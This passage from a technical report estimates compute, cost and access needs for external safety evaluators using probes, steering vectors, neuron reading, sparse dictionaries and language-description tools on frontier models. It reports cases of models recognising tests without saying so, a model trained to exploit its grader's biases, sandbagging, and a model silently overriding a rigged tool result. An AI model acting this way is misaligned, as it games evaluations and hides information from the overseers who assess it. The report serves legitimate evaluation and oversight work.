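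### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder for the open reference model and changes one assumption at a time. All figures are estimates.

| Assumption | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 30 million features, 16 billion tokens, no sparse kernels | 360,000 |
| Sparse kernels with the full saving estimated by Ameisen and colleagues | 12,000 |
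| Faster training steps, with the gain measured by Zhuo and colleagues | 125,000 |
| As inefficient as Draye and colleagues' run | 2.5 million |
| Separate transcoders for each layer | 23,000 |
| 3 million features, with 3.6 billion tokens | 8,000 |
| 300 million features, with 72 billion tokens | 16 million |

The number of features matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Changing it by a factor of ten in either direction gives results from 8,000 to 16 million H100-hours. Software efficiency matters second most. An inefficient training run takes about 200 times as many H100-hours as one with an ideal sparse kernel, though better engineering could close much of that gap. The price of a chip-hour varies far less than either, and the width and number of layers of an open-weight model are known exactly.

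Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so even if the job took only 12,000 H100-hours of arithmetic, about nine hours on 1,350 chips, an evaluator would still need the memory of all those chips or would have to move most of the data to slower memory. A group with 16 chips can train a large dictionary for one layer in about two days and a small one in an afternoon. To train a cross-layer transcoder for the whole model, it would first need a method with far fewer parameters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that all features could share the same conversion from one layer to the next, instead of each having a separate decoder column for every later layer.

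## Cheaper ways to look inside a model

A set of dictionaries for every layer lets an evaluator search for any concept anywhere in the model. Most evaluations concern narrower questions, such as whether the model recognised a test or believed the answer it gave. Several methods can address these with far less compute, though each leaves something out. They all use the model's activations, so the evaluator still needs the 13 to 16 chips that hold the open reference model at 8 bits.

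### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether a text has some property. The evaluator collects labelled texts, for example honest and dishonest answers, runs the model on them and saves the activation vector x at one token of each, usually the last. A standard statistical program then finds a weight vector w and an offset b such that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

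is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. For the open reference model, w has 7,168 entries, and a laptop can fit it.

Running the model on the texts takes nearly all the compute. For 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, this is 0.36 H100-hours by the 2 FLOP rule, or 1.6 at the speed Goodfire measured while recording activations. Storing the last token's activations from every text at all 61 layers takes less than 9 gigabytes, so the evaluator can fit a probe at each layer and keep the one that does best on held-out texts.

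A probe can only find what the evaluator has labelled, and good labels are scarce for behaviour such as deliberate deception. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. They work at Guide Labs, which builds models designed to be interpretable from the start, but the point holds regardless. A probe for lying may, for instance, have learned to detect a topic that was common among the dishonest examples.

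### Steering vectors

An evaluator can test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model runs. Evaluators usually find the direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set, and then add some multiple of it at each token.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that told it it was being tested and those on a matched control prompt, then added that difference at every layer. The model generally stayed coherent when the added difference was a tenth the size of a typical activation. An evaluator can steer a model away from the idea of a test to check whether it behaves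 worse when it is less inclined to think it is being tested.

Computing the vector takes minutes. Adding it at 61 layers takes about 440,000 operations per token, compared with 64 billion for running the open reference model. Most of the compute goes to repeating the experiment with steering switched on. Each repeat of the agent experiment estimated earlier takes another 200 to 1,000 H100-hours, and an evaluator will want to test several steering strengths and at least one random vector for comparison.

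Changing a model's behaviour by editing a direction shows that the direction can control the model, but not that the model normally relies on it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit.

### Reading individual neurons

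An evaluator could read the model's own neurons without training anything. A neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number from the block's input, then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the block's output. It works much like a transcoder feature, except that it is already part of the model. Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded from this that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

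Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, disputed that view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic examples of tangled neurons. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related ones and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay informal and warns that the percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as one job.

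A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and studied a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is an easier test than passages that nearly fit the description.

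Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for two things that look unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both. The researchers switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which words a direction inside the model makes more likely. The lens has to be fitted to each model, according to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*.

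*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports mixed results from using neurons for safety work. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

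In a frontier-scale model, the neurons needed to process a single token are far too many for anyone to read. The open reference model has 2,048 neurons in each expert, or about 47 million in all, of which 1.1 million are active for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested needed 12% of its active neurons when the post counted the expert shared by all tokens. At that share, the open reference model would need roughly 130,000 per token.

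An evaluator can avoid reading most of them by describing only the neurons that matter for the behaviour in question. The estimate has two parts:

- Tigges and colleagues compared neurons' activations with those in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Running that much text through the open reference model to find each neuron's strongest examples would take 360 H100-hours by calculation, or 1,600 at Goodfire's speed. The evaluator needs to keep only the positions of those examples. With 20 for each sign, they fill about 15 gigabytes.
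- Suppose the open reference model itself writes the descriptions, reading 5,000 tokens of examples and writing 200 tokens per neuron. Describing 10,000 neurons would then take about 2.5 H100-hours, and describing all 47 million about 12,000.

Studying neurons in feed-forward blocks reveals little about attention. The evidence also comes from open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the developers knows whether the evidence applies to closed models with undisclosed designs.

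### One layer, or a dictionary someone else trained

An evaluator who wants a dictionary can start with one layer. By the earlier estimates, a small dictionary takes about 16 H100-hours, including recording the activations, and a million-feature dictionary takes 800 H100-hours for training alone. Experiments on small models need even less. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary in about 12 hours on a single A100, an older chip. The risk of using only one layer is choosing the wrong one, since a concept that is clear in one layer may be hard to find in another.

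Interpreting the results also takes effort, because a dictionary produces a new set of active features at every token. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained a dictionary on the averages. With 100 features active at a time, a 1,000-token answer then has 100 feature activations to interpret instead of 100,000.

Reusing a released dictionary takes almost no compute. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, including the dictionaries for Gemma 3. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. But each dictionary fits one layer of one model, so an evaluator can reuse one only if someone has already made it for the model they want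 to study.

A fine-tuned version of that model is a harder case. The evaluator can run the released dictionary on 10 million tokens of the new model's activations and measure how much worse it reconstructs them, which takes under two H100-hours for a model the size of the open reference model. But average reconstruction can be good even when the dictionary lacks a concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a dictionary on general text and tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of the system grading it. The dictionary contained features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. In an earlier study, AI agents solved the same case when their dictionary's training data included the documents used to teach the model this idea, and failed when it didn't. An evaluator rarely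 has a developer's fine-tuning data, so a reused dictionary is most likely to lack the concepts that fine-tuning added.

### Descriptions in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations in words instead of using a fixed list of features. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, is trained to reproduce the activation from that description. Both models first train on summaries written by another model, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples.

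Anthropic published one training compute figure, for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, and raised the share of variance explained from 38% to 71%. If compute scales with active parameters, the open reference model would need about 700 H100-hours for one layer.

An outside reproduction by ceselder, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, allows a second estimate. It reports 800 training steps with a batch size of 522 and groups of eight, which raised the share from 53% to about 78%. If that means eight descriptions for each of 522 activations, with up to 500 tokens per description, the same run on the open reference model would take about 900 H100-hours, two-thirds of them spent writing the descriptions. Both estimates could be several times too low, because software for trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts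 models is less efficient.

The memory needed depends on the training method. *NLA Models* (kitft) lists 71 billion parameters for the verbaliser and 47 billion for the reconstructor in the released version for Llama 70B. Scaled in proportion to the open reference model, the two would have about 1.7 trillion parameters combined, and training all of them would take more than 330 H100s. With adapters, both could in principle share one frozen copy of the model, reducing the requirement to between 16 and 32 H100s.

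Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take nearly two H100-hours, and describing all 10 billion tokens of the agent experiment would take 1.8 million H100-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sampled 50 tokens from each transcript when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. Sampling 10,000 transcripts this way would take about 90 H100-hours.

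The descriptions from this sample suggested that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this awareness in writing. But in a blackmail scenario, the sample missed awareness that the model had openly expressed, because those remarks took up only a small part of a long answer.

The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain false details about the text, such as naming a source that it never mentions, and this did not improve with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Nobody can use the text to verify claims about what the model believes. The verbaliser is a capable language model and might infer things that the activation does not contain, so an evaluator should treat its output as a source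 of hypotheses.

### The case against dictionaries

If dictionaries isolate a model's real concepts, classifiers ("probes") built on their features should beat probes built on raw activations, at least when labels are few or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, using released dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method, once with dictionary-based probes among the candidates and once without. With ample data, they chose a dictionary-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average accuracy. Dictionary-based probes also gave no meaningful advantage when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Probes built on raw activations did better when examples were mislabelled and when the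 test texts differed from the training texts.

Results for steering are similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference of average activations scored 84.5, while applying the same method to dictionary features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, which may explain some of the gap.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual quality scores measure learning at all. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four kinds of dictionary recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most frequent features, which is a problem for an evaluator looking for rare behaviour.

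They then trained dictionaries on real models with some parts held at or near random values. The table compares these with normal dictionaries.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is stronger evidence against the scores than against the dictionaries. In one of the partly random versions, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training could still add a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions.

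The alternatives can mislead too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, dictionaries and even causal tests can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. An evaluator should also run any of these methods on a randomised control, which adds an hour or two of chip time for a probe.

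### What dictionaries still offer

Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods on tasks where the labels a probe needs were already known. A dictionary is trained without labels, so it can find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues also see a role for dictionaries in exploratory discovery, even where simpler methods work better on a fixed task.

Language descriptions are now another option for that role. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions showed that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. Anthropic's researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. In the test with the modified Claude Haiku 3.5, descriptions helped AI agents find the root cause without access to the training data, while dictionaries did not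 reliably help. Anthropic developed the descriptions, but it has also invested heavily in dictionaries.

Dictionaries are still faster than verbalisers. Computing a million features at one layer adds 15 billion operations per token, about a quarter of what the open reference model needs to read the token. A verbaliser needs some 500 times as much compute to write a description as the model needs to read the token. This makes dictionaries, but not verbalisers, practical for monitoring every token of a large experiment, though a probe needs less compute than either.

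The other reply concerns tracing, in which researchers link features into graphs, as Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe. In one case, Anthropic's researchers rigged a calculator that Claude Opus 4.6 was using to return 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Language descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A graph of dictionary features confirmed this and showed that the earlier result had outweighed the tool's. Tracing such a chain requires units at every layer it passes through, so a description or probe at a single layer can't show it.

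Those units may not have to come from a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described using as few active neurons as dictionary features, and traced circuits of about 100 neurons without training anything. If the method also works on a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, tracing one behaviour would mostly take forward and backward passes over a few transcripts, which is well under an H100-hour of arithmetic.

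### How much compute the cheaper methods need

The table gives estimates for the open reference model, with the cross-layer transcoder for comparison.

| Method | H100-hours to set up | H100-hours to use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.4–1.6 | almost none |
| Steering vector | under 0.1 | 200–1,000 per repeat of the agent experiment |
| Neurons, strongest examples | 360–1,600 | 2.5 per 10,000 neurons described |
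| Small dictionary, one layer | 16 | adds 1.5% to reading |
| Million-feature dictionary, one layer | 1,000–3,300 | adds 23% to reading |
| Language descriptions, one layer | 700–900 | 90 per 10,000 transcripts |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | 12,000–360,000 | – |

An evaluator with a defined question should begin with a probe and a steering vector, because the comparisons so far give little reason to expect a dictionary to do better. Setting up a probe, a steering vector, the neuron examples, a small dictionary and language descriptions would take about 2,500 H100-hours, or about a week on 16 chips. The transcoder would take up to two and a half years on the same chips. Only an evaluator who wants to trace computation through the whole model, and finds neurons inadequate for that, would need that much compute.

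## Where the work can run: own cluster, hosted service or developer's machines

The estimates so far assume that evaluators can load a model, change its weights and record its activations. Whether they can depends on whose machines the model runs on. Evaluators can run an open-weight model on their own or rented chips, or pay a company that hosts the model and sells training as a service. For most closed models, they have to use machines the developer controls, with whatever access it allows.

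### The evaluator's own cluster

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own or rented chips can retrain any parameter, record or edit any activation, and keep the same version for years. The developer has no say in the tests and does not need to know about them. The owner of the machines still has some influence, since a cloud company can raise its prices and a university computing centre can give other jobs priority.

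Sixteen H100s cost about $21,500 for four weeks at Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, whether or not they are busy. The evaluator also has to get several pieces of software working together:

- Programs such as vLLM and SGLang divide a model among chips in order to run it, but training requires different software. Reinforcement learning requires both, and the evaluator must copy the updated weights from one to the other after each round of training.
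- The training software must save its state regularly so that a crash doesn't destroy the whole run. For an adapter on the open reference model, the state is about 42 gigabytes, which takes under a minute to save at one gigabyte per second. The 28 terabytes from Applied Compute's full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would take nearly eight hours at that speed.
- Each restart means loading the model again. A terabyte of weights takes 17 minutes to load at one gigabyte per second, and an evaluator who is still fixing errors may restart dozens of times.
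- To record activations at full speed, the evaluator may have to modify the program that runs the model, as Goodfire's engineers did for Kimi K2.

Broken chips are a smaller problem for outside evaluators than for developers. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a group with 16 chips would have an interruption about every four months, and a group with the 1,350 chips needed to hold a cross-layer transcoder for the open reference model would have one every day and a half.

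Few groups publish how many hours of engineering such work takes. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, 80 person-hours were not enough to investigate five much smaller models and set up all the training the team wanted. Author lists give a rough idea of team size but don't show how long anyone worked. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, and the open-source library CLT-Forge has 11.

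Setting up adapter training and activation recording on a trillion-parameter model might plausibly take two to four person-months, though no published measurement supports this estimate. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, that would cost $30,000 to $60,000, more than the chips cost for four weeks. This fits survey evidence that a lack of talent limits AI researchers more than a lack of compute does.

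### Open-source tools for interpretability

Existing software can save an evaluator some of this work. Anthropic has not released the software it uses to train cross-layer transcoders, so Draye and colleagues built CLT-Forge to cover the whole process, from recording activations to displaying the results. Earlier open-source libraries cover parts of it. One from EleutherAI computes activations during training without storing them, and several others work only with small models, about the size of GPT-2.

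After training a transcoder, an evaluator has to work out what each feature represents. CLT-Forge divides the features among the chips and processes millions of tokens of text, keeping only the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A language model can then describe the feature from these passages. Doing all of this in a single pass matters because a transcoder may have millions of features.

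For tracing, CLT-Forge passes the transcoder to Circuit-Tracer, another open-source library. Circuit-Tracer estimates how strongly each active feature raises or lowers each later one on a given prompt, then removes the weak connections. The remaining connections form a graph of the steps that led to the model's answer. The calculation holds attention fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another.

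On GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the transcoders explained about 70–80% of the variance. Roughly 80% of the influence in the graphs passed through features, and the rest through errors the transcoders left unexplained. These results match those of closed-source tools. The open reference model is a thousand times as large as the Llama model. An evaluator could probably reuse the analysis and display tools for it, but would need a different way of recording activations and far more memory for training.

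### Hosted fine-tuning

A hosted service removes most of the engineering. Thinking Machines Lab launched one, Tinker, in October 2025. In December it opened Tinker to everyone and added the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking (*Tinker*).

The evaluator writes an ordinary program that runs on their own computer and sends instructions to Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four basic functions, which generate text, compute gradients on a batch of examples, update the weights, and save the training state. The evaluator chooses the data, the rewards and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). The company handles the chips, scheduling and recovery from failures. As of October 2026, Tinker offered models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which excluded the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

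Tinker trains only adapters, with a default rank of 32. According to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), adapters make the service economical because many customers can share one copy of the frozen weights. Fireworks, another hosting company, also uses adapters to fine-tune Kimi K2.6.

Tinker charges by the token. According to Huynh, Kimi K2.6 cost $4.84 per million tokens for training and $5.49 per million for generating text from 17 July 2026. The table applies these prices to the jobs estimated earlier and compares the results with the cost of chip time for training an adapter on a rented cluster. All the amounts are estimates, and the Tinker figures may be too high because Thinking Machines Lab has since announced price cuts.

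| Job on a model the size of the open reference model | Tinker | Chip time at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, repeated to make 1 million tokens | $5 | under $1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | $484 | $14 |
| Twenty such runs, to find good settings | $9,700 | $280 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | $106,000 | $8,700 |

The last column counts only the chip time needed if the software runs well, but a real cluster also costs money when it is idle or broken. For the $21,500 that 16 chips cost for four weeks, an evaluator could do 44 of the supervised runs on Tinker without setting anything up. A hosted service is therefore the better choice for an evaluator testing whether a little training unlocks a hidden ability. New Tinker users also get $150 in free credit, enough for about 31 million training tokens.

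Long reinforcement learning runs tend to be cheaper on a rented cluster. The chips would cost $40,000 to $80,000 even if the run were as inefficient as DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, but several months of engineering could cancel out the saving. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips and competes with Tinker, but still recommends Tinker for very large mixture-of-experts models because they are very hard to set up.

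Some experiments are impossible on such a service at any price:

- An evaluator can't train all of a model's parameters, so they can't measure what an attacker could do with full fine-tuning or with long further training on new text.
- None of Tinker's four functions returns the model's activations, which rules out probes, steering vectors and dictionaries.
- The evaluator can study only the models on the company's list.

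Evaluators can partly get around the second restriction, because Tinker lets customers download their adapters. They could train an adapter on Tinker, load it with the public weights on 16 rented chips, and study the activations there. Fine-tuning on long agent transcripts is more expensive, since model versions that accept long texts cost two to four times as much.

### Who controls a hosted experiment

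The host can end an experiment by withdrawing the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* once included several Llama 3 models, but by the summer of 2026 the company had retired them and all the other models from Tinker's launch. Doubleword, which runs open-weight models for customers, retired Kimi K2.6 on 30 October, about six months after its release. An evaluator who wants to repeat a test a year later should keep a copy of the weights, the adapter and the training data.

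Hosts also change their software without stopping running jobs. Thinking Machines Lab moved Tinker to newer chips twice in its first year and presents the lack of interruption as an advantage, as it is for most customers. An evaluator comparing results from different months should repeat a reference test each time, in case a software change has affected the scores.

The host may also object to the experiment. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests looks the same to the host whether an evaluator or a criminal does it, so evaluators should get the host's agreement first. They should also consider whether to store hazardous training data on another company's servers.

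Thinking Machines Lab treats this control as a safety measure. *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes the November release of the company's 594-billion-parameter model Inkling 2 Small. Customers could at first use and fine-tune the model only on Tinker, and the company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. It regards a fine-tuning service as a middle stage between letting people query a model and giving them the weights, because the company can monitor customers' use and revoke their access.

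During that stage, any paying customer could fine-tune a closed model with their own data and loss function. A developer can therefore sell this kind of access to a large model without handing over the weights. But anyone who tests Inkling on Tinker is using the developer's own machines, which creates problems of independence.

### Remote interpretability

The US National Deep Inference Fabric offers a similar service for looking inside open-weight models. Northeastern University leads the project, with funding from the National Science Foundation. Researchers use their own computers to write a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. The service runs the program on a copy of the model that many users share and sends back only the results the researchers asked for.

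Downloading activations from a hosted service suits methods that need few of them. To fit a linear probe for every layer of a model the size of the open reference model, an evaluator needs about 9 gigabytes of activations, which take a little over a minute to download at one gigabit per second. The training data for a sparse dictionary is much larger. Activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer fill 43 terabytes. Recording them would occupy a shared model for many hours, and downloading them would take another four days. An evaluator would therefore need to train the dictionary next to the model, on chips and disks that the service had set aside.

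A service whose users share the same copy of a model is also poorly suited to fine-tuning all of the model's weights. As with Tinker, researchers depend on the operator to load the model they want to study. They can't examine a closed model this way unless its developer provides the weights.

### Levels of access to closed models

For closed models, an evaluator's options depend on what the developer agrees to. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model into three main levels. The table's last column matches these levels to the jobs described earlier.

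| Depth | What the evaluator can do | Jobs this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | read the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning; in some cases use a version without refusal training or switch off safety filters | large experiments |
| Grey-box | see the probabilities of tokens and some activations; fine-tune on their own data | supervised fine-tuning, linear probes |
| White-box | see and change all activations; see gradients; fine-tune with their own loss function | custom reinforcement learning, steering vectors, dictionaries |

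Black-box access can include a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, which lets an evaluator rule out refusal as the reason for a low score. But the evaluator can't rule out sandbagging, because detecting it may require fine-tuning, which needs grey-box access.

The evaluator also needs information about the model. A developer might disclose only the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and a list of safety measures. It might also describe its own test methods and the share of hazardous material in the training data, or go further and provide full test reports and let evaluators search the data. This information can save compute, because an evaluator who knows which elicitation methods the developer has tried can use their chip-hours on others.

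Charnock and colleagues combine depth and information into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. They consider it suitable for minor updates and models that pose little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It suits a dramatic rise in capabilities, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the results.

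Developers often restrict evaluators to black-box access, according to the same paper. Some have recently let evaluators read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful, but METR could not check it. Developers have sometimes sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers, as with GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud service. Evaluators can use such a service to train a closed model on their own examples, but only under the company's usual rules and safety filters.

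### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The most detailed official rules on access are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

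Developers that sign the Code must have independent external evaluators assess these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which the institute uses to grade AI companies, summarises the terms for evaluators in Appendix 3.4 of the Code. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, for example to its activations, gradients and reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. They must have relevant expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

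Appendix 3.2 of the Code also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely misusers of the model could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes fine-tuning among its examples of suitable methods. An evaluator who asks to fine-tune a closed model can therefore cite the Code in support.

Developers still have considerable discretion under these requirements. They needn't use external evaluators if they can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts, or if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed a full assessment. To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raise no materially different risks, so the exemption shouldn't cover a new model that is clearly more capable than its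 predecessors. The word "appropriate" adds to this discretion, because the Code doesn't specify when black-box access is enough. Charnock and colleagues match each of their three levels to one of the standards the Code mentions, from "best practice" to "more innovative" methods, but this is their own interpretation.

The Code is more specific about time. Charnock and colleagues report that it sets at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. They note that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, and AISI had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

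A short window rules out some experiments no matter how many chips the developer provides. For example, the reinforcement learning run estimated earlier takes more than four and a half days. An evaluator with a week could complete one such run but wouldn't have time to fix a mistake and rerun it. Four weeks would allow several attempts.

For other jobs, more chips can make up for a shorter window. The agent experiment, with 10,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each, would take about 167,000 H100-hours on the larger hypothetical model by the 2 FLOP rule. The developer would have to provide about 250 chips to finish it in four weeks, or 1,000 to finish it in one. The Code calls for adequate resources and staffing, but compute that is adequate for a set of short questions could be far too little for this experiment. Evaluators should therefore agree with the developer on a number of chip-hours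 before they start.

Evaluators can also prepare on an open-weight model, since open models are only a few months behind closed ones. They can write and debug the test software and estimate the token budget on a rented cluster, then use the whole access window for the closed model.

### Why developers keep the weights

Evaluators could avoid these limits if developers gave them the weights, but the security argument against this is strong. The larger hypothetical model would take up 5 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A thief could fit it on a single large hard drive or send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in 11 hours. The thief could then train away the model's refusals for a few hundred dollars in chip time, and the developer could never withdraw the copy.

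A developer that signs the Code must also protect its models against theft and unauthorised access (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial web edition). The Code defines one kind of attacker, the "non-state external threat", as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A small nonprofit or a university cluster with hundreds of users would struggle to keep such a group out, and an evaluator holding weights from several developers would be an especially attractive target.

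The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, many closed models will meet this condition within a year of their release. Their developers could then give evaluators the weights without breaching the commitment, although they might still withhold them to protect trade secrets. Access would come too late to inform the decision to release the model, but early enough to study how its hidden reasoning or safety training worked.

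The argument is weaker against deep access on the developer's own machines, because the weights never leave them. But Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can work out a model's width from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and that activations and gradients might let them reconstruct some of the parameters. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or leak a method for getting past the safety filters.

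Most tests produce results much smaller than the model, so developers can reduce the first risk by limiting how much data leaves their site. For the larger hypothetical model, a linear probe or steering vector for one layer takes up 33 kilobytes at 16 bits. A dictionary with a million features for one layer takes up about 69 gigabytes, or 1.4% of the size of the weights. The activations used to train the dictionary would take up about 100 terabytes for 3 billion tokens, but they could stay on the developer's disks.

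Charnock and colleagues also propose safeguards that other industries use for auditors:

- Evaluators can work through an interface that gives them selected internal data but no direct access to the parameters.
- Their accounts can expire automatically and give access only to what the test requires, with a log of everything they do.
- For the most sensitive material, they can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises after a background check.

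All of these take the developer's staff time, which may be scarce just before a release. A shared standard for evaluations would shorten the negotiations, and a dedicated contact person could handle the evaluators' requests.

### The problem of relying on the tested company

These safeguards protect the developer but do less for the evaluator's independence. Some reduce it, because the developer can see from a complete log of the evaluator's work exactly what the tests contain. The developer could then train its next model on those tests, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would overstate how safe that model is. The developer also controls how many chips the evaluators get, how quickly faults get fixed, and which version of the model they test. Even when the developer acts in good faith, the evaluator has no result if a training run fails on the fourth day of a one-week window and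 nobody is free to help.

The Code's definition of an "independent external" evaluator rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator who can't run tests without the developer's chips, software and staff depends on it operationally in the everyday sense. But the Code also expects developers to provide these resources, so the definition presumably covers only lasting dependence, not the practical needs of one evaluation. The definition also requires evaluators to be free to reach their own conclusions, with contracts and conflict-of-interest rules to protect that freedom.

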